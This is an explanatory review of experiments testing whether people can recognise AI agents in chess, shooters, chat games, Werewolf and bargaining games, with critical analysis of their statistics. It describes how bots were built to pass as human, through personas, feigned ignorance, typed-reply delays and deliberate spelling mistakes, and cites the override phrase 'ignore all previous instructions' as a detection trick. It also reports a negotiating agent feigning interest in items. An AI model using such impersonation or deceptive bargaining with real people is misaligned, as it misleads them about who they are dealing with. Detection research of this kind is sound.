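The results for Stockfish are harder to interpret, because a player who ignored style and called every opponent that won an engine and every opponent that lost a human would have produced a similar pattern. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend repeating the test with opponents and players of comparable strength. Style may also have mattered, since players used words such as "strange", "weird" and "illogical" more often against the weakened Stockfish than against any other opponent, including the full-strength version, which beat them more heavily.

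All the false alarms also came from games against the same person. A more cautious or more erratic human player might have been judged an engine far more or far less often, which would have changed every d′ in the table.

### One mistake, two verdicts

After each game, the players said whether particular moves had revealed what the opponent was. Eisma and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o to summarise the answers. Players who recognised full-strength Stockfish pointed to its precision and its deep understanding of the position. Those who took Maia for a human mentioned blunders, missed checkmates and pieces given away.

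But simple mistakes also led some players to call the human an engine, because they took the errors for the play of a low-level program. Weakened Stockfish sometimes missed an available checkmate. Some players thought only a badly adjusted engine would do this, while others thought an engine never would.

Eisma and colleagues conclude that such verdicts depend heavily on what a player believes about humans and computers. They found the same in earlier research on self-driving cars, where some observers attributed hard braking to human aggression and others to a sensor reacting late. Their conclusion fits the reasons the players gave, but the experiment did not test whether changing players' beliefs would change their verdicts.

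If beliefs matter this much, skill at chess may not stop a player from mistaking an engine for a human. Stronger players were somewhat more likely to recognise full-strength Stockfish, but also somewhat more likely to take Maia for a human. Eisma and colleagues suggest that stronger players saw that Maia's moves were human-like but did not realise that an engine could play that way. However, with only 24 players, neither correlation with rating (about 0.37 and 0.38 in size) was statistically significant.

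The researchers also recorded the players' eyes to see whether they reacted differently to engines. Koerts compared how long players looked at one spot and how their pupils changed after the opponent's moves, and found no significant differences between the four opponents. The recordings were not very accurate, because the players had to talk and could not rest their heads on a support.

Eisma and colleagues argue that a Turing test in chess measures whether a program can play the kind of suboptimal moves people play, and is a poor measure of its intelligence. Full-strength Stockfish fails the test because it plays too well, but club players who were trying to spot an engine still took it for a human in 12 of 48 games.

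### Short replays of a newer chess agent

For a newer test, Harini, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent*, connected a language model with 14 billion parameters to the chess engine Lc0. Their agent, LLAMIA-14B, receives the engine's assessment of a position as text, which is the usual method, and also receives the engine's internal numerical representation of the position, converted into a form the language model can process. For comparison, they trained a second version that receives only the text.

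The researchers recruited 14 members of university chess clubs, all rated at least 1700, and first tested whether they could pick out bots in 20 recordings of play. The 12 who got at least 14 right went on to the main test. Each watched ten replays of ten half-moves, five by each side, at a fixed three seconds per half-move and without clocks. They then said which of the two players was the AI.

Participants correctly picked out LLAMIA-14B in 39% of trials and the text-only version in 72%. When both players were human, they answered "Neither" in 83% of trials. Harini and colleagues compare the 39% with a chance level of 50% and conclude that skilled players cannot reliably distinguish LLAMIA from a human.

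Whether 50% is the right comparison depends on when participants could answer "Neither". Suppose that a participant who cannot tell the players apart answers "Neither" with probability q and otherwise picks a side at random. This participant will name the AI with probability

(1 − q) / 2

which is 50% only if q is zero. With three equally likely answers it is 33%.

The paper mentions the "Neither" option only in connection with the human-only replays. If only those replays offered it, 50% is the right chance level for LLAMIA, but the option itself revealed that both players were human, so the 83% is weak evidence that participants could recognise people. The 39% would also not be clearly below chance. The 12 participants made 120 judgements across replays with LLAMIA, with the text-only version and with humans only. If about 40 of those judgements concerned LLAMIA, random guessing would give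 a result that low roughly one time in ten.

If "Neither" was available throughout, participants appear instead to have been fairly good at spotting LLAMIA, although they missed it more often than not. They accused it 39% of the time, more than four times the rate for any particular human. In human-only replays, they accused one of the two players only 17% of the time, or about 8.5% per player.

The comparison between the two versions does not depend on this, as long as both had the same answer options. Participants found the text-only version much easier to identify, and most of the clues they named for it were about style, such as moves that "felt too consistent". They could name no clue in 38% of cases for LLAMIA and 5% for the text-only version.

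Harini and colleagues write that LLAMIA, unlike Maia, achieved this without supervision from human moves. But the training data they describe includes 500,000 Lichess positions, each paired with the move a person had played, which casts doubt on that claim. LLAMIA may therefore be another example of how training on human games affects an engine's style.

The test is also weak evidence of how well players can recognize a machine opponent in a real game. The participants were spectators who saw five moves a side, with no clock and no stake in the result. A player sees the whole game and can set problems for the opponent, but also has a position to defend.

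### Bots and humans with judging guns

Players have less time to think in shooters than in chess, but much more movement to watch. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) proposed a test for such games and reported on its first competition, the 2K BotPrize. Programmers entered bots for Unreal Tournament 2004, in which players run through three-dimensional arenas and try to kill each other.

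In 2008 and 2009, a judge met one bot and one human in each match and rated how human each seemed. No bot fooled most of the judges in either year. From 2010, the human players were also the judges. Besides their ordinary weapons, they carried a "judging gun" to tag opponents as human or bot. A bot's humanness rating was the percentage of tags it received that were "human", and it needed 50% to win the main prize.

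The players knew that bots were present, and about half of the participants were bots.

The bots' ratings rose over the years. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, who built the University of Texas at Austin's bot UT^2, report in *UTˆ2* that it received 27% in 2010. New Atlas reported that the best rating of 2011 was 37.5%. In 2012 two bots passed 50%. The table combines the bots' results from Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen's *BotPrize 2012 Champion* with the human average from UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012).

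| Player in 2012 | Tags that said "human" |
|---|---|
| MirrorBot | 52.2% |
| UT^2 | 51.9% |
| Human players, on average | 40% |
| ICE-CIG2012 | 36.0% |
| NeuroBot | 26.1% |
| GladiatorBot | 21.7% |
| AMISBot | 16.0% |

Both winning bots were rated more human than the average human player, but the small number of judgements makes this weak evidence. MirrorBot was tagged "human" in 12 of 23 judgements and UT^2 in 14 of 27, so one fewer "human" tag would have put either bot below 50%. Risto Miikkulainen, the professor on the UT^2 team, said the result was "not a fluke", and the team had also won a warm-up competition the month before. Even so, UT^2's true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about a third to more than two thirds.

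The human players' 40% means that they judged each other to be bots 60% of the time, a very high false-alarm rate. This makes 50% a strange target for a bot, since most humans presumably missed it. The six bots' average rating was 34%, so judges correctly identified them 66% of the time, only slightly more often than they mistook humans for bots. Judges could recognise the weaker bots to some degree, but they mostly tended to call everyone a bot.

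*Bot Believability Assessment* reports that the best judges in a later test, set in a shooter, were those who played video games most often, especially games with combat. In the chess experiment, however, rating had no clear effect. The difference may be because frequent players of shooters have met many bots, while the chess participants played against engines only a few times a year.

### How the winning bots came to look human

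UT^2's builders handled movement and fighting separately. For movement, they recorded the paths people took through the levels. When the bot got stuck on an obstacle or needed to explore, it replayed a recorded path from near its position, so it spent less time caught against walls, a common and very visible failing of bots.

The builders used neuroevolution to teach the bot to fight. This method creates many small neural networks, keeps those that perform best and varies them over many generations. The networks had to deal as much damage as possible while taking little and avoiding collisions with walls. Because this process would have produced perfect aim, which no human has, the builders made the bot's shots less accurate when it moved quickly or fired from far away.

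The UT^2 team gave its bot some human handicaps and, within those limits, did not need to reward it for fighting like a human. UT Austin reports that a network evolved to play well also turned out to act much as people do. Maia, by contrast, learned directly from human decisions.

The team also made UT^2 imitate human grudges, even though they lose points. People in these games often pursue a rival who has annoyed them even when an easier target is nearby. UT^2 also pretended to use the judging gun, since a player who never tagged anyone would have stood out.

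Mihai Polceanu programmed MirrorBot to mimic another player's actions in real time, which TechRaptor's *Unreal Turing Test* describes as "borrowing" that player's humanness. When it was not mirroring, the bot navigated using a conventional map of points, and Polceanu worked to hide signs of this method, such as a brief stop at each point. Mirroring may have been persuasive partly because a judge who dodged or jumped and saw the other character do the same could take it for a response.

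### Half an hour without words

How a player responded to others also mattered in a slower game. *Behavioral Cues of Humanness in Complex Environments* reports results from 66 students who had never played Don't Starve Together, a game about gathering food and materials to survive in the wilderness. Each student played for 30 minutes with one other player, with chat switched off. The two could attack each other, but they could also share food and hunt together, so the other player was not always an opponent.

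The researchers told the students beforehand that they would have to say whether the other player was a human or an AI. A third of the students played with another student. Another third played with a simple agent that followed fixed rules, returning gifts and attacks but never making the first approach. The rest played with a "social" agent, which chose how to treat the human based on its own need for food and equipment and its estimate of whether the human would cooperate or compete.

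Ten of the 22 students with a human partner judged that partner to be human, as did seven of the 22 with the social agent and five of the 22 with the simple agent. So 68% of students with the social agent and 77% of those with the simple agent correctly identified it as a machine, but 55% of those with a human partner also thought they had a machine. Accuracy was 57% for the human and social-agent groups together and 61% for the human and simple-agent groups, neither significantly better than chance. With 22 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate ability to tell humans from agents.

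The researchers also discarded 17 of the original 83 participants because of incomplete data or technical problems. The technical problems included agents that ran into a wall or stood still for more than half the session. Excluding these sessions was reasonable, but it probably made the agents seem more human than they would have otherwise, and players of commercial games do meet bots with these faults.

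The reason participants gave most often was that their partner did not interact with them enough. This clue was misleading, because they also gave it for human partners (33%, compared with 45% for the simple agent and 23% for the social agent). The human partners were beginners, busy learning how to survive. Participants gave as a reason that their partner did interact with them in 43% of the cases where they judged the partner human, and in 7% of those where they judged it an AI.

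Participants made little use of a more useful clue, how close their partner stayed to them. The simple agent stayed about 41 centimetres away on the monitor on average, compared with 110 for humans. Yet distance did not differ significantly between the partners participants judged human and those they judged AI. They had half an hour to observe their partner's distance, but they may not have known that beginners usually wander off on their own.

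Participants described the social agent as random or unpredictable in 32% of cases, for instance because it attacked for no reason. Nobody described a human or the simple agent this way. Participants also trusted the social agent less than they trusted human partners. But its behaviour did not clearly show that it was a machine, since people in online games also attack each other for no reason.

### Agents under assumed names on public servers

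All these players knew they might be facing a machine. DeepMind, Google's AI company, has come closer to ordinary play by entering agents on public game servers under names that did not identify them as AI.

At the end of December 2016, an unknown player, mostly using the name Master, began beating professionals on the Asian Go servers Tygem and Fox. It won all 60 of its fast games, including some against world champions. On 4 January 2017, DeepMind confirmed that Master was a new version of its program AlphaGo. DeepMind had made no public announcement before then, but many Go players already suspected an AI because Master played about ten games a day with hardly any rest and nobody could beat it.

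An opponent's strength was better evidence of a machine here than in the Dutch experiment. Eisma and colleagues point out that a world champion who loses to an unknown opponent would think it very unlikely that the opponent is human, because no human is stronger. The Go players also had good reason to consider that they were facing an AI, because an earlier version of AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in a public match in March 2016.

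AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, played on the game's European servers in 2019. Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced beforehand that AlphaStar would play some ranked matches, and only people who had opted in could meet it. These players knew they might face AlphaStar, but not in which matches. Most of their opponents were still human, so a single odd manoeuvre should not have convinced them that they were playing the AI.

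AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league, and was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. Some humans were still as good or better, so its results, unlike Master's, did not rule out a human player. DeepMind had also limited how fast AlphaStar could act and how much of the map it could see at once, which removed two of a machine's clearest advantages.

DeepMind seems not to have published how many opponents recognised either agent, so neither case shows how often players can detect an AI. The suspicions about Master were also based partly on its growing public record of wins. A player who faced it once had only one loss to judge by, and professionals often lose fast games to other humans.

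## Games in which finding the AI is the task

In some games, warned players win by identifying which participants are machines. They can question a suspect as bluntly as they like, whereas the warned Diplomacy players had alliances to protect. Results from these games therefore suggest how well people could detect AI agents under favourable conditions. Most of the games are typed chat, so players can judge tone, spelling, speed and personal detail as well as answers to trick questions.

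### Two minutes with a stranger

The Israeli company AI21 Labs ran the largest of these games, *Human or Not?*, online in 2023. More than 1.5 million people played it in the first month. Each player chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their chat partner was a person or a bot. The two took turns, with 20 seconds and at most 100 characters per message, so each usually sent four or five messages.

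The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4. The developers gave them personas with a name, a job, a home town and a temperament, and told some of them to use slang or make spelling mistakes. They also delayed the bots' replies to imitate typing, gave them local news and weather, and programmed some to leave a chat if the other player insulted them.

Players guessed correctly in 68% of games. They were right 60% of the time when the partner was a bot and 73% of the time when it was a human, so their hit rate was 60% and their false-alarm rate 27%. That gives

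d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.27) ≈ 0.25 + 0.61 ≈ 0.87

On average, bots seemed more machine-like than humans by a little less than one standard deviation, but many bots still seemed more human than many people. A player with this sensitivity who saw one bot and one human side by side would pick out the bot about 73% of the time.

The three percentages are consistent only if about 38% of the chats were with bots, although the developers write that players met an AI at least half the time. If the share was 38%, a player who always answered "human" would have been right in about 62% of games, not far below the overall figure of 68%. The d′ of 0.87 doesn't depend on the share of chats that were with bots, but it probably understates how well players could tell bots from people who behaved normally, because some of the humans were pretending to be bots.

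These results are now history. They concern the language models of 2023, in chats too short for much questioning.

### Which questions exposed the bots

*Human or Not?* also compared chats in which players behaved differently. The d′ values in the table follow from the two rates beside them.

| What the player did | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 60.0% | 27.0% | 0.87 |
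| Was very polite | 52.2% | 19.1% | 0.93 |
| Talked about social media trends | 55.4% | 20.3% | 0.97 |
| Used phrases typical of an AI | 54.6% | 19.5% | 0.98 |
| Asked for something AIs usually refuse | 64.9% | 25.2% | 1.05 |
| Was rude or vulgar | 63.6% | 23.8% | 1.06 |

Players who talked about social media trends recognised more of the humans but missed more of the bots, mostly because they were more willing to call any partner human. Players who were rude or made forbidden requests identified both humans and bots more accurately. Language models often refuse such requests or answer them evasively, so the requests had some value as a test. The gains were small, however, and the players who set these traps may have been better at the game to begin with.

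Rudeness also helped players prove that they were human. Human partners recognised rude players as human 86.7% of the time, compared with 73% for human players in general. But bots could exploit the assumption that a rude player is human, and players identified vulgar bots only 52.1% of the time.

Spelling was a poor way to spot bots. In 26,000 chats where a player commented on spelling, the hit rate fell to 54.7%, probably because players took a bot's deliberate mistakes as proof that it was human. Personal questions made almost no difference. Players asked about relationships in 650,000 chats and about opinions in 400,000, and recognised about 60% of the bots, which could draw on the life stories in their personas. The hit rate rose to 68% in 2,500 chats about geopolitical conflicts. Without the false-alarm rate for those chats, it is unclear whether the bots answered badly or the topic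 made players more suspicious.

Some players switched to a foreign language, because a bot might understand it while claiming to know only English. Others asked their partner to spell a word backwards, which was hard for language models of the time because they process text in chunks of several letters. The developers describe both tricks but give no success rates.

### A person and a machine side by side

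A player who talks to one partner at a time has to compare that partner with their own idea of how humans write. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) used this format for five-minute chats. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, real people 67% of the time, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 22% of the time. These figures give a d′, a measure of how well participants distinguished each program from real people, of about 0.34 for GPT-4 and 1.21 for ELIZA. GPT-4 passed in the sense that most verdicts on it were "human", but participants gave that verdict more often to real people.

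Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, instead had each interrogator chat with a person and an AI at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then choose the one that seemed human. An AI's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator chose it over the real person, so random guessing would produce 50%. The researchers recruited 126 psychology students from the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed 1,023 games. They first circulated the results as a preprint in 2025.

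| AI and prompt | Win rate with students | Win rate with Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Every language model received an instruction to convince the interrogator that it was human, along with information about the game and recent news. The persona prompt also instructed the model to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. Jones and Bergen had picked the prompt and the two strongest models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the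 73% win rate reflects a well-chosen combination of model and prompt.

A win rate of 73% also means that the interrogators were not guessing. When people choose between two candidates, d′ equals √2 × z(share of correct choices). With 27% correct choices, d′ is about −0.87, which happens to be the *Human or Not?* value with the sign reversed. The interrogators evidently detected a difference between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Someone who learned to reverse that judgement could have done well against this agent.

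Most interrogators asked questions that were easy for a language model to answer. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked whether the witness was human in 19% and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least effective, perhaps because training data contain many descriptions of both.

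Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few did either, and Jones and Bergen point out that those who did may have been more skilful. Interrogators most often explained their verdicts by citing writing style (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%), but they were more often right when they cited a gap in the witness's knowledge or how it handled questions. An AI that knows too much can give itself away, so it has to feign ignorance convincingly.

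The researchers then tested whether five minutes had been too short. They had 205 Prolific participants play 396 games of 15 minutes, with nearly three times as many messages, against Llama and the newer GPT-5. Jones and Bergen count three systems that reached a win rate of at least 50% when suitably prompted. Only GPT-4.5 and Llama had done so in the five-minute games, so GPT-5 must be the third. Extra time alone therefore did not let interrogators identify GPT-5 reliably.

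### When slang points to the machine

A Finnish test of a later model shows how a plausible cue can make detection worse. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish speakers to catch ChatGPT 5.2 more often than Americans had caught earlier models, because models are trained on less Finnish than English and everyday Finnish differs considerably from the written standard. In May 2026, 36 participants each asked at least three questions and compared another participant's answer with ChatGPT's. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes.

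In their final verdicts, 17 participants correctly identified the human, 16 mistook the machine for the human, and three were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had decided in advance that the model would pass if the result did not differ significantly from chance, and it passed. This criterion favours the machine in a small study, because the model also passes when there is too little data to detect a difference. With 36 games, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about a third to about two thirds.

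The more interesting finding concerns how participants reached their verdicts. The researchers classified the main reason behind each of 178 judgements, made after individual questions, and scored each type of reason as

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A score of zero corresponds to chance. Judgements based on language scored −0.35, well below chance. Those based on signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes, scored 0.14, and those based on the known strengths and weaknesses of language models scored 0.29. Only 24 judgements were of this last type, and their advantage was not quite statistically significant. The two researchers also disagreed at first about how to classify 39% of the judgements, so these scores are approximate.

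Colloquial Finnish misled participants most. They cited it as a sign of a human 23 times, and were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. The prompt, which ChatGPT had written, called for everyday expressions, incomplete sentences and small hesitations. The human answer sometimes looked tidier. One participant took the machine for the human because its answer had a missing comma and a slang verb form. The human's answer, advice to their younger self to buy Bitcoin, was in full sentences.

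In earlier games of this kind, people tried to pass as members of a group they did not belong to, and language was the best way to expose them. In this game, language misled participants, which Segersven and Henttonen attribute to a mismatch between the model's abilities and what participants believed it could do. This is consistent with *Human or Not?*, where attention to spelling also lowered the hit rate. Writing style is a useful cue only if the agent's developer has not anticipated it.

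The developers of *Human or Not?* delayed their bots' replies, and Jones and Bergen timed each reply according to the length of the messages, so a fast answer could not expose the machine. School students playing against agents whose replies were less carefully timed noticed how fast they answered.

### School students against their own doubles

*Detecting AI Impostors* reports how middle-school students at a US summer camp did in DoppelBot, in which players vote out AI doubles. The students sat in the same room but could not see each other's screens or talk. Each round began with a question everyone had to answer, such as which superpower they would choose. After 100 seconds of chat, the students voted, and a participant with a majority of the votes left the game.

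The doubles ran on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. After every message in the chat, the program decided whether to reply. If so, it drafted a message and then rewrote it in the style of the student it was imitating, using that student's earlier messages as a guide. On the second day, the students filled in worksheets about their slang and favourite topics, and the researchers used the answers to make that day's doubles more convincing. The doubles' messages became more like the students' own by several measures of wording and meaning.

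Even so, 86.7% of the students' votes on the second day went to an AI, up from 79.3% on the first. The improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The researchers do not give the students' scores for each round, but their statistical analysis of 215 votes indicates that accuracy rose from round to round on the first day and hardly changed on the second.

These percentages overstate how well individual students could recognise a machine, since even a random first vote in a three-student game would be right 60% of the time. Each student also had one easy target, because they could see that a participant claiming to be them was a fake. Since students discussed their votes in the chat, one student's good guess could lead to several correct votes.

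Two researchers who knew the game later labelled the transcripts without time pressure and scored about 92% for each day, so there were still plenty of clues. The consistency of their scores also suggests that the second day's doubles were not simply easier to spot.

At first, many students judged participants by how they wrote. Some voted out classmates whose grammar was too good. Others looked for repeated sentences, outdated slang such as "fam", or replies that came faster than anyone could type. One student noticed that the doubles kept announcing their hobbies, which a real student would have no reason to do among friends.

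On the second day, more of the students' messages drew on things the doubles could not know (15.4%, up from 3.0%), and fewer were random or irrelevant (9.0%, down from 37.7%). One student asked what colour the wall was. Another asked how many people were in the chat, and the doubles answered six, although everyone in the room knew that only three were human. These questions worked because the students shared a room, which strangers in an online game don't.

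### Language models as detectors

DoppelBot tested whether gpt-4o-mini and two other language models could tell from the same transcripts if each participant was a human or an AI. The best F-score was 0.684, which gpt-4o-mini achieved with the first round alone. Its score was 0.623 with two rounds and 0.658 with all three, so more conversation did not help. Answering "human" every time would have scored 0.651, and only three of the 18 combinations of model, instructions and number of rounds did better.

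*Detecting AI Impostors* compares these scores with the students' 86.7%, but the two are not comparable. The students' figure is the share of votes that correctly identified an AI, while the models had to classify every participant, and their F-score measures how well they identified the humans. The models also had only the text. They scored close to what always answering "human" would score, which is better evidence than the comparison with the students that they were poor detectors.

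In *Human or Machine?* (2026), a test with spoken dialogues, people also did better than AI models. They were right 72.8% of the time, while nine models averaged 45.3%. Several of the models called almost everything human. General-purpose models that receive only instructions therefore seem to do worse than people, although the statistical model that Zhao and colleagues built for short written answers did far better. Players who ask a chatbot whether their opponent is a bot have little reason to trust the reply.

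### What a group changes

An agent in a two-person chat has to answer every question, but in a group it can leave a hard question to someone else, speak only when it has something safe to say, and benefit when suspicion falls on other players. The human players also have to divide their attention among several suspects.

The DoppelBot agents made some use of this freedom. There were as many doubles as students, but the doubles sent only about half as many messages. One example in their instructions recommends that a participant who has already given enough proof stay silent, because another reply would look worse. But the doubles timed their messages badly, and students noticed that they were always the first to answer the opening question.

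*Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that put 17 people and 19 AI agents, which ran on four small open models, into anonymous chat rooms of four for three minutes at a time. Everyone then had to name the humans in the room. The agents wrote about 3.5 times as many messages as the humans, and each message was more than three times as long. Humans averaged 5.3 words per message and made about twice as many spelling mistakes.

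The researchers report that the human participants had an accuracy of 0.721, a precision of 0.500 and a recall of 0.658. They say an answer counted as correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else, in which case random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. But the three figures also fit a simpler method that scores each verdict about a participant separately. Under that method, always giving the more common answer would also have produced an accuracy of 0.721. The participants would still have had some ability to tell AI from humans, with a d′ of about 1.07 whether "AI" or "human" counts as the positive answer.

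That is far above the d′ of about 0.12 for unwarned participants in Yan and colleagues' group chats. The warning may explain part of the difference, and so may the agents' talking too much. An agent whose messages matched the humans' in length and number would remove two of the plainest clues. Spelling may also have mattered. Participants were least accurate against the model that made the most spelling mistakes and most accurate against the one that made the fewest, but four models are too few to establish a pattern.

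An AI agent can hide more easily in Werewolf, also called Mafia. A few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to vote them out before the werewolves eliminate everyone else. Players expect each other to lie and evade questions, so they may attribute an AI's odd behaviour to its secret role.

In *Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024), researchers had people play Werewolf with language models and interviewed them afterwards. All the participants said that the models were easy to recognise because they kept urging others to provide information and did not analyse the game themselves. One model also accused a player of staying silent when that player had not yet had a turn to speak. These remarks describe real weaknesses of the models of the time. However, each game seems to have had only one human, who knew that every other player was a machine, so the remarks do not show that the participants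 could have found a hidden AI.

Groups can also make detection easier, because players can compare notes and set traps together. In DoppelBot, one student told the others not to answer questions, so that anyone who did would look like a machine. But a confident player can also lead the rest to vote out a human. How much a group helps therefore depends partly on whether its members form their own opinions before hearing everyone else's.

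### Whether practice helps

Players seem to get better at recognising a particular kind of agent the more they meet it, but the evidence is weak. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports a 2023 online test in which people who had played more games and knew more about language models were more accurate. This may be because practice and knowledge help, or because people who are good at the game keep playing. In their three-party test, Jones and Bergen found an effect of the number of games only among Prolific participants, and no effect of knowledge about language models in either group.

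The DoppelBot results are closer to a test of practice, since the same students played on two days and learned after each game who had been an AI. Students also described changing their approach. One, who had voted out two humans in the first game, including one for "talking like an AI", later reported knowing which patterns to look for. But the students also spent the time between the games together at the camp, and no comparison group played again without learning the answers, so it is impossible to say how much the feedback contributed.

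Practice may also teach rules that fail against a different agent. A student who learns that the machine says "fam" and answers first has learned about only one program, running on one small model. Questions about shared surroundings or experiences should stay useful longer, because the agent has no access to these. Training with feedback could be more useful if it showed players which of their rules no longer work. Most of the Finnish participants who trusted colloquial speech were wrong, and the game gave them no reason to change their minds during play.

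## Bargaining and economic games with chat

In most bargaining and economic experiments, players earn money or points for good deals, not for working out whether their opponent is an AI. Detection is therefore mostly incidental, and few researchers have measured it well.

### What each kind of game lets a player see

In a division game, two players split a set of goods, usually without knowing how much the other values each item. They negotiate in a single conversation, which may end without a deal. A player sees the opponent's offers, refusals and wording, but no later moves to compare with what the opponent said.

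Repeated dilemmas provide that comparison. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. When players can send messages before each round, they learn whether the other player keeps promises, retaliates and forgives.

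Persuasion games pay players for changing someone's mind. The person being persuaded usually sees few of the other player's actions but more text than in the other games, including arguments and replies to objections.

*Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (Skaggs and Crandall, 2025) uses a trading game without chat in which several players compete for popularity. In each round, a player can keep tokens, give them to others or use them to attack. Gifts raise the recipient's popularity, and kept tokens protect against attacks. Players can judge each other only by who helps or attacks whom.

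The researchers trained agents on a few hundred records of human play. They tried to reproduce the variety among human players, because a group of agents that all behave like the average person may not look human. In a user study, participants struggled to tell these agents from human players, much as the chess players did with Maia, the engine trained on human games.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

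The best-known claim that a bargaining agent went undetected comes from Facebook, now Meta. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), pairs of players divided five to seven books, hats and balls by typed chat. Each player had private values for the items, totaling 10 points for the whole set. The values differed between players, so good deals were possible, but the two players could not both get the full 10 points. After ten turns they could give up, in which case both scored zero.

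The team collected 5,808 dialogues between workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. It trained a neural network to imitate these conversations. The network learned to write fluent messages but gave in too easily, so the researchers tried two ways to make it bargain better.

One method was reinforcement learning, in which the agent negotiated thousands of times with a fixed copy of the imitation model and training strengthened whatever had led to high scores. Between these negotiations, the researchers also trained the agent to imitate human dialogues so that its messages stayed close to English.

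The other method, rollouts, worked during the negotiation. The agent drafted ten possible messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the highest expected score. The calculation gave less weight to endings in which the two sides might record different deals, since a mismatch scored zero for both.

The table shows how four versions of the agent did against people. The scores count failed negotiations as zero.

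| Version of the agent | Agent's score | Human opponent's score | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With rollouts | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The version with both methods outscored its human opponents, and Facebook said it matched the performance of human negotiators. But pairs of people in the original dialogues averaged 6.0 points and reached a deal 80.1% of the time. The agent gained its advantage by bargaining so hard that many people ended up with no deal and no points.

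Some of the agent's tactics looked human. In one negotiation, only the two hats had any value to the agent, but it first asked for everything except the ball. When the human refused, it asked for just the hats and presented this as a compromise, though it still got the full 10 points. Its odder habits included a tendency to repeat the same demand in different words. It also sometimes opened a message with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed its human partners.

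### "Most people did not realize"

In the post announcing this research, Facebook wrote that "most people did not realize they were talking to a bot". Lewis and colleagues write more cautiously, in brackets, that "few appeared to realize they were in conversation with machines". Neither source gives a number or explains how the researchers knew. The paper reports scores, agreement rates and the efficiency of the deals, but doesn't mention asking players whether their opponent was human. "Appeared" suggests that the researchers noticed few remarks about bots in the chats, so the claim would cover only suspicion that players voiced unprompted.

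The players also had less reason to be suspicious than players who are merely not warned about AIs, because the researchers had told them they were interacting with other humans. People tend to accept such statements. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) labelled some human players as AIs, and only 9.2% of participants said afterwards that they had doubted the label.

The remark also covers all four versions of the agent together. The imitation version wrote the most human-like messages, while the versions trained or programmed to win wrote less like people. People may have noticed the stubborn agent with the "I agree" habit more often than the mild one, but this can't be checked without counts for each version.

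### Dilemmas with ready-made messages

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, asked players whether they thought their partner was a human or a machine. The researchers built S# ("S sharp"), an algorithm for repeated games. It chooses from a set of strategies, such as offering a fair split and punishing anyone who breaks it, and switches when its earnings fall below a level based on its past earnings. Each strategy comes with matching messages, so the algorithm can announce a plan, complain about a betrayal or threaten revenge.

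In the final experiment, 66 volunteers played the prisoner's dilemma and two other games with each other and with S#. The interface hid the partner's identity. In some conditions, players could send messages before each round, but only from a fixed list. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" because they are free to send and not binding.

Cheap talk doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether the partner was a person or the AI agent S#. Players judged S# to be human about as often as they did actual people, with no statistically significant difference. The researchers conclude that many participants could not distinguish S# from a human.

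This is better evidence than Facebook's remark because it compares judgements of the agent with judgements of real people, but it is still imprecise. The study's comparisons of behaviour use 36 pairings of each type. With 36 judgements of each kind of partner, a gap of 20 percentage points could easily fail to reach significance.

The players did have clues. S# sent significantly more hateful and threatening messages than people did, and people sent more praise. S# also usually did what it had proposed and rarely abandoned cooperation once both sides had settled into it, whereas many of the humans broke their word. This reliability might have made a player who was looking for a machine suspicious, but players in a dilemma hope for a reliable partner, so they had little reason to treat it as a warning sign.

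### An hour of debate for points

Players had more evidence to judge from in the debate game mentioned in the first section, because they could converse freely. In *Testing the Limits of Large Language Models in Debating Humans* (Flamino, Modi and colleagues, 2024), students argued about which of four diets best combines nutrition with concern for the climate. Each group of six had an hour for private one-on-one conversations. A player earned one point for changing another player's mind and three for ending the game with the most common opinion, and the top two players received double pay.

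In 17 of the games, agents running on GPT-4 and Llama 2 filled three of the six seats, and nobody told the students beforehand. The agents differed in stubbornness, confidence, favourite diet and grammar, and some wrote entirely in lower case.

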